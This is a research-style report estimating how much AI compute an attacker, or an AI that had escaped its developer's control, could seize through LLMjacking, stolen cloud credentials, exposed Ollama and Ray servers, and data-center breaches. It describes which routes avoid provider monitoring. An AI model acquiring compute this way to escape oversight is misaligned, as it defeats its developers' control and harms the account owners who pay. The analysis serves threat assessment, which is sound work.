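# How much useful AI compute could be seized by compromising machines and cloud accounts

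## What counts as useful AI compute, and who has it?

AI researchers use "compute" to mean processing capacity for training and running AI models. Most of it consists of specialised chips in data centers, which companies buy or rent. Criminals have long hijacked other people's machines and accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and some now do so to run AI. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would have a stronger reason than criminals to do this, because it would need hardware to run. A model is a large file of numbers with a program to run it, and can do nothing on its own. The hardware such a system could seize and keep would limit how many copies of it could run, how fast they could work and whether it could train anything new.

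AI systems can now break into software cheaply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in an offline sandbox and without human input. But most of the world's machines are close to useless for large AI models, so an attacker who breaks into many of them may still gain little useful compute.

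### The units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model's output on a vast body of examples. A training run is a single enormous job, measured in total FLOP. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Each answer takes little computation compared with a training run, but inference continues for as long as people want answers.

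A plain count of AI chips would be misleading because their performance differs so much. Epoch AI, the research group that produced most of the estimates below, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. In Epoch AI's data, an A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, counts as about 0.32 H100e, and an H20, which Nvidia designed to fit US export rules for China, counts as about 0.15.

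The H100's peak is roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which no real job reaches. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. At that rate, one H100 does 0.4 × 2 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 7 × 10^19, operations in a day. Figures in H100e are based on published specifications, so the same figure can represent far more useful compute in one place than in another.

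### Memory, links and ordinary servers

To run a model, a chip needs the weights in memory that it can read quickly. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it reads all the weights that the model uses for that token. When it serves only a few users at once, it spends most of its time on this reading, so faster arithmetic barely helps. The H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100 on the H100e scale, which measures arithmetic speed, yet it has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster.

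The largest models need more memory than any one chip has, so several chips each hold a part and exchange intermediate results for every token. In standard training, each chip processes its own batch of examples, and all the chips must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step begins. In both cases, slow links leave fast chips idle. H100s inside one server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, while a home connection with 100 megabits a second of upload sends about 12.5 megabytes a second.

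*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s, and the choice of measure matters a lot. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, where models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold over one year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Recent chips evidently do a good deal more inference per H100e than older ones. An intruder who mostly finds older cards therefore has less inference capacity than you would expect from the H100e count.

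Ordinary servers provide much less useful AI compute, because AI work is mostly matrix multiplication (multiplying large grids of numbers) and general-purpose processors (CPUs) are poor at it. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google's first TPU had 29 times a CPU's throughput on neural-network inference. If we assume that an ordinary server does a hundredth of an H100's work, which is generous for many machines, a million servers come to 10,000 H100e on paper. That is less than 1% of the roughly 1,475,000 H100e at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, before any loss from the slow links between the servers. The newest server processors have built-in matrix units and can do better than a hundredth, but even at a tenth, a million servers would equal only about 7% of Colossus 2.

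### What a thief might gain

The word "compute" covers several different prizes, and reports of theft often run them together.

Of these, the ability to query someone else's model gives the least control. A stolen key to a model service lets its holder send requests and receive output at the owner's expense, but gives no access to the weights or the chips. This may be very valuable to a person, since the model can be among the best available. An escaped AI, however, could not use the key to run itself on the service. It could only use another model, on the provider's terms, and the provider could see every request. This kind of access is most naturally measured in tokens or dollars, and converting it into H100e requires further assumptions about how many tokens a chip produces.

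Rented chips are a more valuable target. With some cloud credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a cloud account), an attacker can start machines with AI chips and run any software on them, including a model whose weights the attacker supplies. The account's quota, the cloud company's supply of unused chips and the growing bill all limit how much compute the attacker can get.

An intruder who controls a physical machine, whether a company server or a home PC, has no usage quota or bill. But they are limited to the hardware already there, which is often running the owner's work.

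Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big clouds rent out machines and also host models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so a single cloud account can give access to both. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, with 50% as an upper bound. On a base of 1.7 million H100e, 25% is about 400,000 H100e. Someone with a stolen key can send requests to the hosted models but cannot run anything else on that hardware.

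### The world stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. By May, Epoch AI had a fuller count of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, fewer were running at that point, about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two.

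The count covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and excludes gaming cards, laptops and phones. Epoch AI says most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but it expects the effect on the total to be small.

Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the newest figures, from November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly chip additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in its third fiscal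 quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they would add roughly 33 million, bringing the cumulative total to a little over 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. With the same installation lags, perhaps 33 to 42 million of that would be running.

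*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) provides a partial check on the projection above. It reports that more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction in July 2026, total about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with the projection of about 33 million sold by the middle of the year. The 44 million is probably too high, because the sites' 12 million includes unfinished buildings. A rough estimate for late 2026 could be 40 million H100e running.

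### Owners and users

Five American hyperscalers (the largest data center operators), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which may number 100,000 or more in a year but are too few to change these shares much.

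The developers of the most capable models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies with huge fleets, but share them with advertising systems and, at Google, with outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five largest developers had in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column below divides each median by 16 million and by 12 million H100e, two possible totals for what may have been running at the time.

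| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4–5% |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million that were running. Epoch AI judges that the true share was probably under half, and expects it to rise because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute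 faster than the world as a whole. All five estimates are a year old and the developers' fleets have grown since, but they are still the right ones to compare with the world total, which has the same date.

For a thief, the first consequence is that the largest blocks of chips are the hardest to take unnoticed. The hyperscalers and the leading developers have security teams, and they have money riding on every machine. Supply is also tight: Epoch AI mentions a rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour during 2026. Little of this capacity can be sitting idle, so anyone who took a large block of it would be taking it from a paying customer or an internal team that was waiting for results. None of this makes a theft impossible. (An AI that misused the cluster its own developer had given it would be a different problem, since it would not have to seize anything.)

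Owners other than the five hyperscalers hold 29% of the stock, or 3.5 to 4.6 million H100e if it was running in the same proportion as the rest at the end of 2025. Only part of this is spread among many owners. Chinese companies hold 0.6 to 0.8 million, SpaceXAI holds another 0.6 million, and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave hold some of the rest. The remainder belongs to many owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other", for which there is no good public breakdown. Ordinary intrusions mostly affect this last group and consumer machines, which the count excludes.

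One percent of the running stock at the end of 2025 was 120,000 to 160,000 H100e. That is more than the 100,000 in Colossus 1, which was the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But it is only a tenth or slightly more of the compute listed for Anthropic in the table.

Some of the hyperscalers' own chips are also within reach, because every hyperscaler except Meta rents part of its fleet to customers. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Someone with a stolen customer account can use these rented chips without breaking into the data center, but only up to that customer's limits. Those limits run to hundreds of thousands of chips for a customer like OpenAI, but very few accounts have limits that high.

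## How much AI compute can stolen cloud credentials reach?

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run language models at the account owner's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024 by analogy with cryptojacking, the hijacking of machines to mine cryptocurrency. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, traces the practice from a few early incidents to an underground marketplace. Most of the evidence about stolen cloud access comes from LLMjacking, so it mainly concerns access to models. Documented cases of thieves renting chips on stolen accounts are much rarer.

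Model access can still be valuable, even though the provider keeps control of the model. The holder of a stolen key can run an agent program on a cheap server and have it call the model at every step, or run hundreds of such programs at once. An escaped AI might reach other copies of itself this way, if its developer sells access to the same model. But those copies would run under the developer's safeguards, and the developer could cancel the key at any time.

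A stolen cloud account that can rent GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) lets whoever controls it run any model whose weights they have, without a model provider monitoring them. The cloud company knows that a machine is running and what it costs, but does not normally inspect the programs on it.

The September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) includes a suspected case of hackers running AI in breached cloud environments. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running an open-weight model there, where companies that sell commercial models could not see it. The headline of *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) omits this uncertainty. Small open-weight models fit on a single server,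 so the group may not have needed much hardware.

### What the thefts have cost

The first widely quoted figure was a theoretical maximum. In May 2024 Sysdig warned that LLMjacking could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, based on the price of Anthropic's Claude 2 models and the assumption that an attacker would use an account's full quota in several regions around the clock. Later that year, with the more expensive Claude 3 Opus on the market, Sysdig raised this potential cost to over $100,000 a day.

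The use that Sysdig observed probably cost far less than $100,000 a day. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, on 11 July 2024, or about one a second. Those 85,000 requests would cost $100,000 only if each cost about $1.18. Claude 3 Opus then cost $75 per million output tokens, so if output made up the whole cost, each reply would have to be some 15,700 tokens long, or around 12,000 words.

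By November 2026, actual bills had reached the level of the earlier theoretical ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled that year. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the main findings. In some incidents, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. Victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

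These are observed charges from the worst cases. Companies tend to call in Mandiant when a breach is serious, so a typical theft is probably much smaller. Google also describes cases at the bottom of the range, in which people get a company's customer-support chatbot to write code for them.

In several of the incidents, the victim had not been using AI services until the attackers switched them on (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). A company that has never used AI can therefore still receive a large AI bill. A thief is much less likely to be able to rent GPUs through that company's account, because cloud companies usually make customers apply for access to them.

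### From dollars to chips

At $3 per H100-hour, or $72 a day, a thief who could spend $100,000 a day on rented chips could rent about 1,390 H100s. A total of $1 million would pay for that many for ten days, or about 460 for thirty days. Those 1,390 H100s would be about 0.1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and 0.0035% of a world stock of 40 million H100e.

The $3 rate is low, so it gives a high estimate of the compute a thief could get. It was a common price at specialist AI clouds in 2025, and GPU prices have risen since. Epoch AI puts the rise in 2026 at 30%, which would bring the rate to $3.90. The largest clouds charge more. In mid-2025, after a price cut, Amazon's list price for a server with eight H100s was about $55 an hour, or just under $7 per chip.

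Older chips provide less compute per dollar. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* prices the Amazon server that one intruder rented at about $32.77 an hour. That server type has eight A100s, which together count as about 2.6 H100e.

| Price basis | Cost per H100e-hour | H100e for $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $3.00 | 1,390 |
| Round figure plus 30% | $3.90 | 1,070 |
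| Amazon's H100 server, mid-2025 list price | $6.88 | 610 |
| Amazon's A100 server at $32.77 an hour | $12.80 | 325 |

Large customers negotiate discounts, so a thief using one of their accounts would get more chips per dollar than the last two rows show. Even so, 1,390 chips is better read as an upper figure for $100,000 a day than as a typical one.

A bill for model output implies even less hardware, because the price of a token has to cover the developer's research, staff and profit, and chips that sit idle when demand is low. The provider also serves many customers at once on the same chips, so it does not set any aside for the thief. Google's figures cover "resource consumption" in general, and some of that money may have gone on rented GPUs. But if most of it went on tokens, dividing the total by the rental price of an H100 overestimates the number of chips.

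The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that show how large the gap can be. Over 24 hours, its main models ran on an average of about 1,814 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At DeepSeek's list prices, that day's tokens would have brought in $562,027. That is about 320 chips for every $100,000 a day, less than a quarter of the 1,390 above. A developer with higher margins would need fewer chips per dollar of sales, and one with less efficient software would need more.

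Request counts give a second check. In one of Google's cases, Sugue reports, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s could process about 73,700 input tokens a second or generate about 14,800 output tokens. At those rates, if each call sent 5,000 tokens and received 1,000, the calls would keep about 19 chips busy. With ten times as many tokens per call, they would keep about 190 busy. Hundreds of thousands of stolen calls may therefore occupy only a few servers, though a model larger than DeepSeek's would need more.

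### The resale market

Many LLMjackers resell the access they steal. According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), some groups break into accounts while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool many stolen keys and sell access to the models behind them. Google expects criminals to prioritise LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on because it is so profitable.

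Resellers charge customers very little and probably earn only a small part of what their victims lose. Sugue reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while it ran up almost $1 million in costs for a single victim. The service would have needed nearly 1,700 monthly subscriptions to take in a tenth of that sum.

Anyone with $60, including an AI, could in principle get model output this way without breaking into anything. Morin similarly says that human criminals no longer need technical skill to misuse AI infrastructure because they can buy access to it. But a buyer has even less control than the thief, because the reseller can read the requests too and the service lasts only while the reseller keeps finding new keys.

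Google lists GPU provisioning among the ways LLMjackers profit, alongside reselling tokens. A newcomer who wants GPUs would therefore be competing with established criminals for the best accounts.

### The supply of stolen logins

Stolen credentials are plentiful, but the headline numbers measure different things. One of the best known comes from Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that the company Pillar Security studied between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine, honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. These honeypots were decoys that researchers had set up to look like exposed AI services, so the count indicates how hard criminals are looking for such services, not how many working logins they have.

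In a campaign that came to light at the end of November 2026, one attacker used a largely automated system built with AI to steal over 50,000 credentials from more than 19,000 victim machines, according to CloudSEK's *React2Keys*. The campaign lasted ten days, according to *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The stolen credentials were for AI platforms, cloud accounts, databases, payment systems and cryptocurrency services, and only some of these relate to compute.

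According to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026), the attacker used stolen tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get model output at the victims' expense. The attacker used the stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims, which ordinary servers can do without GPUs. The thefts therefore helped pay for further thefts, which is one reason to expect more campaigns of this size.

CloudSEK linked the 19,000 machines to over 400 organisations, an average of at most about 47 machines each. This matters because GPU limits apply to accounts, so fifty credentials for one account reach no more chips than a single credential with the same permissions.

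Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reports that a similar campaign compromised 766 servers within 24 hours. About 196 of them (26%) held cloud credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Personal computers yield less. The identity company Okta examined data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected machines and found Anthropic login tokens on 404 of them (7%) and Amazon tokens on 245 (4%), including tokens for ordinary shopping accounts. Only 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not expired when the data appeared online in August 2026.

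Some credentials are exposed on public web pages. *Exposed API Credentials* (Boksic, 2026) summarises a study by researchers at Stanford, UC Davis and TU Delft, who scanned 10 million web pages and found 1,748 working credentials for AWS, OpenAI and other services.

### Quotas and chip shortages

Amazon, Google and Microsoft set quotas that limit how much even someone with full control of a cloud account can rent, and they document these quotas publicly. Amazon measures its quotas in virtual CPUs, with separate limits for each region and each family of machines. In 2025 the published default for its P family, which includes its most powerful Nvidia servers, was zero, so customers had to apply before they could rent one.

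Amazon counts a server with eight H100s as 192 virtual CPUs toward a customer's quota. Renting 1,390 H100s would require 174 of these servers and a quota of about 33,400 virtual CPUs. Very few customers have reason to ask for that much. Microsoft also sets quotas in virtual CPUs, by region and by machine family. Google limits the number of GPUs in a project, both in total and by region, and does not allow GPUs on free-trial accounts.

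Customers can ask Amazon to raise their quotas. Amazon approves small increases automatically and sends larger requests to its support staff, who may refuse them or grant only part of the increase. A thief can use whatever quota the account's owner already has, but a sudden request for hundreds of GPU servers from a small retailer's account would attract scrutiny.

Amazon and Google both warn that a request within quota can still fail because no suitable machine is free. Such failures must be common for the newest chips while supply is so tight. Customers who need many chips at a set time reserve them. Under one Amazon scheme, as of 2025, a customer could book up to 64 servers (512 H100s) as much as eight weeks ahead, with payment in advance. Companies that need larger blocks generally negotiate a contract.

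Model providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute, and some limit monthly spending. In 2025 OpenAI's highest standard tier capped spending at $200,000 a month, so a thief could not have run up $1 million in a month on such an account. Account owners can set lower caps, as Google now recommends, but many have not even set up a billing alert.

Access to AI models through a cloud account does not guarantee access to chips, as a break-in from early 2026 shows. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who used AI to gain administrator rights over an AWS account. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder then used Bedrock to run models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Amazon. The intruder next tried and failed to start a P5 server,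 which has H100s. A quota or a shortage could have caused the failure.

With administrator rights over the company's cloud account, the intruder did start one A100 server, equivalent to fewer than three H100s. At eSecurity Planet's price of $32.77 an hour, it would have cost the victim about $790 a day.

### What share of logins opens GPU capacity?

The best evidence comes from Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*. Between August 2022 and August 2026, the company collected AWS keys that had turned up in public places, such as code archives and AI training datasets. On 10 August 2026 it tested 10,616 of them and found that 88% still worked, although half of the live keys with a known creation date were more than five years old. Only 768, or 7% of those tested, gave full control of a company's account.

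Few of the accounts had large bills. The researchers could see the July bills for 1,059 of them, and the median was three cents. Fifty bills (4.7%) were over $1,000, and nine (0.85%) were over $10,000. The bills totaled $420,631, enough to rent about 190 H100s for the month at $3 an hour each.

Past spending is an imperfect guide, since a thief can spend far more than the owner usually does. But cloud providers normally grant GPU quotas only on request, and owners with three-cent bills have seldom needed to ask. Amazon had also spotted and restricted 929 (12%) of the 7,590 live keys that belonged to individual users within an account.

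Freshly stolen keys may be more useful than those in Truffle Security's sample, which anyone could have found and many of which came from abandoned experiments. The November campaign took its keys from servers in use. But keys on working servers often have narrow permissions. A key that lets a website store photographs may be unable to start any machine.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how many stolen logins can rent GPUs, so any estimate has to combine sources. If 26% of the 19,000 machines in the November campaign held AWS credentials, as in the Cisco Talos sample, that would be about 4,900 machines. This estimate assumes that between 0.85% and 4.7% of those credentials can rent GPUs, which are Truffle Security's shares for accounts that spend over $10,000 and over $1,000 a month. If every credential belonged to a different account, about 40 to 230 accounts could rent GPUs. Renting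 one server with eight H100s through each account would give the attacker 330 to 1,800 H100s. Renting ten servers through each would give 3,300 to 18,000.

But many of the credentials probably belong to the same accounts. If the machines belonged to only about 400 organisations, and each had one AWS account, the 4,900 credentials would lead to around 100 accounts. One to five of these would have a useful GPU quota, and at one to ten servers each, they would provide 8 to 400 H100s. The 400 organisations are only those that CloudSEK could identify, so the true figure should lie between the two calculations. Accounts with Google, Microsoft and the specialist AI clouds would add to the total.

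A reasonable guess is that the ten-day campaign could have reached a few hundred H100s, and more than a few thousand would be surprising. At $3 an hour each, 300 H100s cost about $22,000 a day, well within the range of bills Google has seen.

This guess is most likely to be far too low if a thief gets into a single exceptional account. A company that trains its own models may have a quota for thousands of GPUs, and one login that controls it could give access to more compute than all the other stolen logins together. Logins with such broad control do leak occasionally. Truffle Security found 130 live keys with unrestricted control of a "management account", which governs every other AWS account in an organisation, though most organisations with such accounts do not train models. A thief who got into an AI company's account would also find much of the quota already in use.

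## How much can be taken from compromised GPU servers?

Some owners of AI hardware leave it open to the internet, so an intruder may not need a stolen login to use it. Security companies that scan the internet count hundreds of thousands of servers running AI software. These counts are the best starting point for estimating how much compute intruders could take from small owners, but they cover only the software, and we mostly have to guess which chips it runs on.

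### What internet scans count

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own hardware. It normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, but owners can open it to the internet, and many do so without a password. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such machines with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices. The resulting report, *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), describes 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, found over 293 days.

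Far fewer hosts were available at any one time. About 36% turned up only once, though some of these may be home machines whose internet provider kept giving them new addresses. About 23,000 persistent hosts, 13% of the total, turned up more than 100 times each. They made up 76% of the 7.23 million observations, an average of about 240 each, which fits roughly daily scans. If the scans were daily, the researchers saw at most 24,700 hosts on an average day, so 23,000 is a fair estimate of how many an intruder could have reached at once.

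About 5,000 hosts had high capability and an average uptime of 87%. "Capability" here refers to the model server's features, such as letting a model call other software, not to the power of the machine's chip.

SentinelLABS gives no GPU counts, so the models are the main clue to the hardware. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the model formats observed were compressed (quantised) to about 4 bits per weight to save memory. At that precision, a 14-billion-weight model takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card or a good laptop, whereas an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

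SentinelLABS interprets the small, compressed models as a sign of limited hardware. This is probably right for most hosts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Ollama usually downloads a 4-bit version unless the user asks for another. If someone with an H100 accepted the default, their machine would look just like a laptop.

The hosts' locations don't show whether they have GPUs either. By one classification, 32% were on hyperscalers' networks and another 32% on telecom and home networks. But a machine rented from Amazon or Google may not have a GPU, since Ollama also runs on ordinary processors, only more slowly, and machines without GPUs are much cheaper to rent.

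### A rough bound for small servers

If we assume each of the 23,000 persistent hosts has a tenth of an H100's computing power, together they would equal 2,300 H100s. Nvidia's T4, a small data center card from 2018 that many clouds still rent out, does about 7% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of 2022, does about a third as many as an H100, and a server without a GPU might do a hundredth as many. The table below shows how the total changes with these inputs.

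| Hosts | At 0.01 H100e each | At 0.1 H100e each | At 0.3 H100e each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (capable, with high uptime) | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 23,000 (persistent) | 230 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 175,108 (every host seen) | 1,750 | 17,500 | 52,500 |

The middle figure, 2,300 H100e, is about 0.006% of a world stock of 40 million. Renting that much compute at $3 per H100e-hour would cost about $166,000 a day, so all these servers together amount to little more than the worst single-account thefts Google has reported. The last row is unrealistic because every host seen in nearly ten months would have to be online at once.

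The middle row could still be too low if a few of the hosts are very powerful. If 1% of the persistent hosts, or 230 machines, had eight H100s each, they would add 1,840 H100s and nearly double the total. Scans of this kind cannot rule that out. However, a server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its owner has more reason than most to secure it.

Anyone who finds an open model server can send it requests while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS expects this to appeal to people who write spam or phishing messages in bulk. Using one of these servers is much like using a stolen key to a model service, except that the models are smaller and no provider is watching for abuse. An escaped AI could give these servers simple tasks, but to run its own software on one, it would have to break into the machine.

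Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses with AI services in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025. If each host had a tenth of an H100's compute, the total would be about 29,400 H100e. That is almost certainly too high, because many of these addresses must belong to short-lived or very small machines.

A scan count can also shrink on closer inspection. In August 2026, Censys (2026) removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems, such as the computers that run factories, after concluding that they were probably not real control systems.

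### Exposed servers, infected servers and GPUs

Ray is an open-source framework that splits computing jobs across many machines. AI companies use it for training and inference, so a Ray server is more likely than an Ollama host to give an attacker access to powerful hardware. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from Oligo Security, describes a criminal campaign against Ray servers that may have begun more than a year before the company discovered it in November 2025. Oligo's scans found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it published its first report in March 2024.

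The 200,000 figure counts exposed servers, meaning those that answered a scan. Some were honeypots, and Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or already compromised. A server is infected only if an attacker's software is running on it, which an outside scan often cannot detect. Even a count of infected servers would not give the number of GPUs, since an infected machine may have eight or none.

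The count of exposed servers can also understate the amount of hardware attackers could reach, because one Ray server can direct a whole cluster. The criminals got into one cluster with more than 1,000 active machines, and their software ran the processors at full load on about 60% of the cluster. Oligo estimated that renting the cluster would cost more than $3 million a year.

A cluster of a thousand machines that costs $3 million a year costs about $342 an hour, or 34 cents an hour for each machine. Oligo gives $3 to $4 an hour as the price of a single A100, so most of the machines cannot have had one. They were probably ordinary servers. If each did a hundredth of an H100's work, the whole cluster would be worth about 10 H100e. Even if the entire $342 an hour had paid for H100s at $3 an hour each, there would have been only about 114 of them.

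The criminals could still make money from these machines because they mostly mined Monero, a cryptocurrency whose mining method suits ordinary processors. A large mining operation can therefore control a lot of hardware that would be nearly useless for AI. Oligo found that the attackers also sought out GPUs and had got into at least one cluster of A100s, but it does not give a total for the GPUs compromised.

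Without that total, any estimate for Ray depends on guesses about three numbers: the share of the 200,000 exposed servers that intruders could control, the share of those that have GPUs, and the number of GPUs in each. If these are 10%, 5% and two A100s, intruders would control 1,000 GPU servers with 2,000 A100s, or about 640 H100e. Lower guesses of 2%, 2% and one A100 give about 26 H100e, while higher guesses of 30%, 10% and four A100s give about 7,700. Even the high estimate is 0.02% of the world stock.

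A new attacker would share these machines with others. Lumelsky and Elbaz found several criminal groups on the same clusters, shutting down each other's mining software and sometimes the owner's work. Adding up the machines each group claims to control would therefore count many machines more than once.

Some of the compromised machines also held passwords and keys for cloud accounts. An intruder who wants AI chips may gain more from a cheap server that stores the login to a well-funded cloud account than from a server with a GPU.

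The central estimates for Ollama and Ray add up to about 3,000 H100e, and the high estimates (6,900 and 7,700) to nearly 15,000. Intruders may be able to take more than this from small and medium-sized owners, because the figures leave out servers that don't respond to scans but could be reached through an employee's laptop or an undiscovered software flaw.

The specialist AI clouds and other owners outside the five American hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies had perhaps 2.3 to 3.2 million H100e running at the end of 2025. As an illustration, a flaw that gave an attacker control of 1% of that would yield 23,000 to 32,000 H100e, several times as much as all the exposed servers in the central estimates. AI systems are now good at finding such flaws, so these flaws may be a more serious risk than the exposed machines, although owners would start repairing their systems as soon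 as a flaw became known.

### What one large breach would be worth

A single large data center has far more compute than all these small servers together. The 60 or so largest sites in the world average about 200,000 H100e each, counting unfinished buildings. A site with 300,000 H100e, a fifth the size of Colossus 2, has 130 times the compute of the 23,000 persistent Ollama hosts in the central estimate.

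One percent of the site's 300,000 H100e would give an intruder 3,000 H100e, as much as the central estimates for Ollama and Ray combined. Those chips would also be in one place with fast links between them, so they could run or train large models that 23,000 scattered machines could not.

Controlling a customer's account does not bring an intruder close to this. When a customer requests a machine, the cloud company's management system checks the account's quota, finds a free server, starts it and begins billing the customer. The customer's software then runs inside a virtual machine, an isolated part of the server that behaves like a separate computer, or inside a container, a lighter form of isolation.

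Breaking through the isolation between customers gives an intruder one physical server. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, since repaired, in Nvidia software that many AI clouds use to run customers' containers on GPU machines. The flaw could have let one customer's program take control of the physical server. But a server usually has eight GPUs, and customers who rent H100s from the largest clouds often get all eight, so an intruder who broke out of such a customer's virtual machine would gain few or no extra GPUs.

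To control a fleet of servers, an intruder needs to break into its management system or get the login of someone who runs it. Hackers have gained this level of control at least once, in August 2023, when they got into the central administration systems of CloudNordic, a small Danish hosting company, and encrypted the disks of all its servers. Most of its customers lost their data. The hackers wanted a ransom, and they disabled the servers instead of using them.

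In the best-known case at a hyperscaler, from the same year, a China-linked group obtained a Microsoft signing key that let it forge logins for customers' email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and that Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key. The board described a theft of email, and there is no public evidence that the group started any machines. But the case shows that one stolen secret can open many customers' accounts, even at a company with a very large security budget. A comparable secret for the system that allocates servers would be far more useful to a compute thief than any customer's password.

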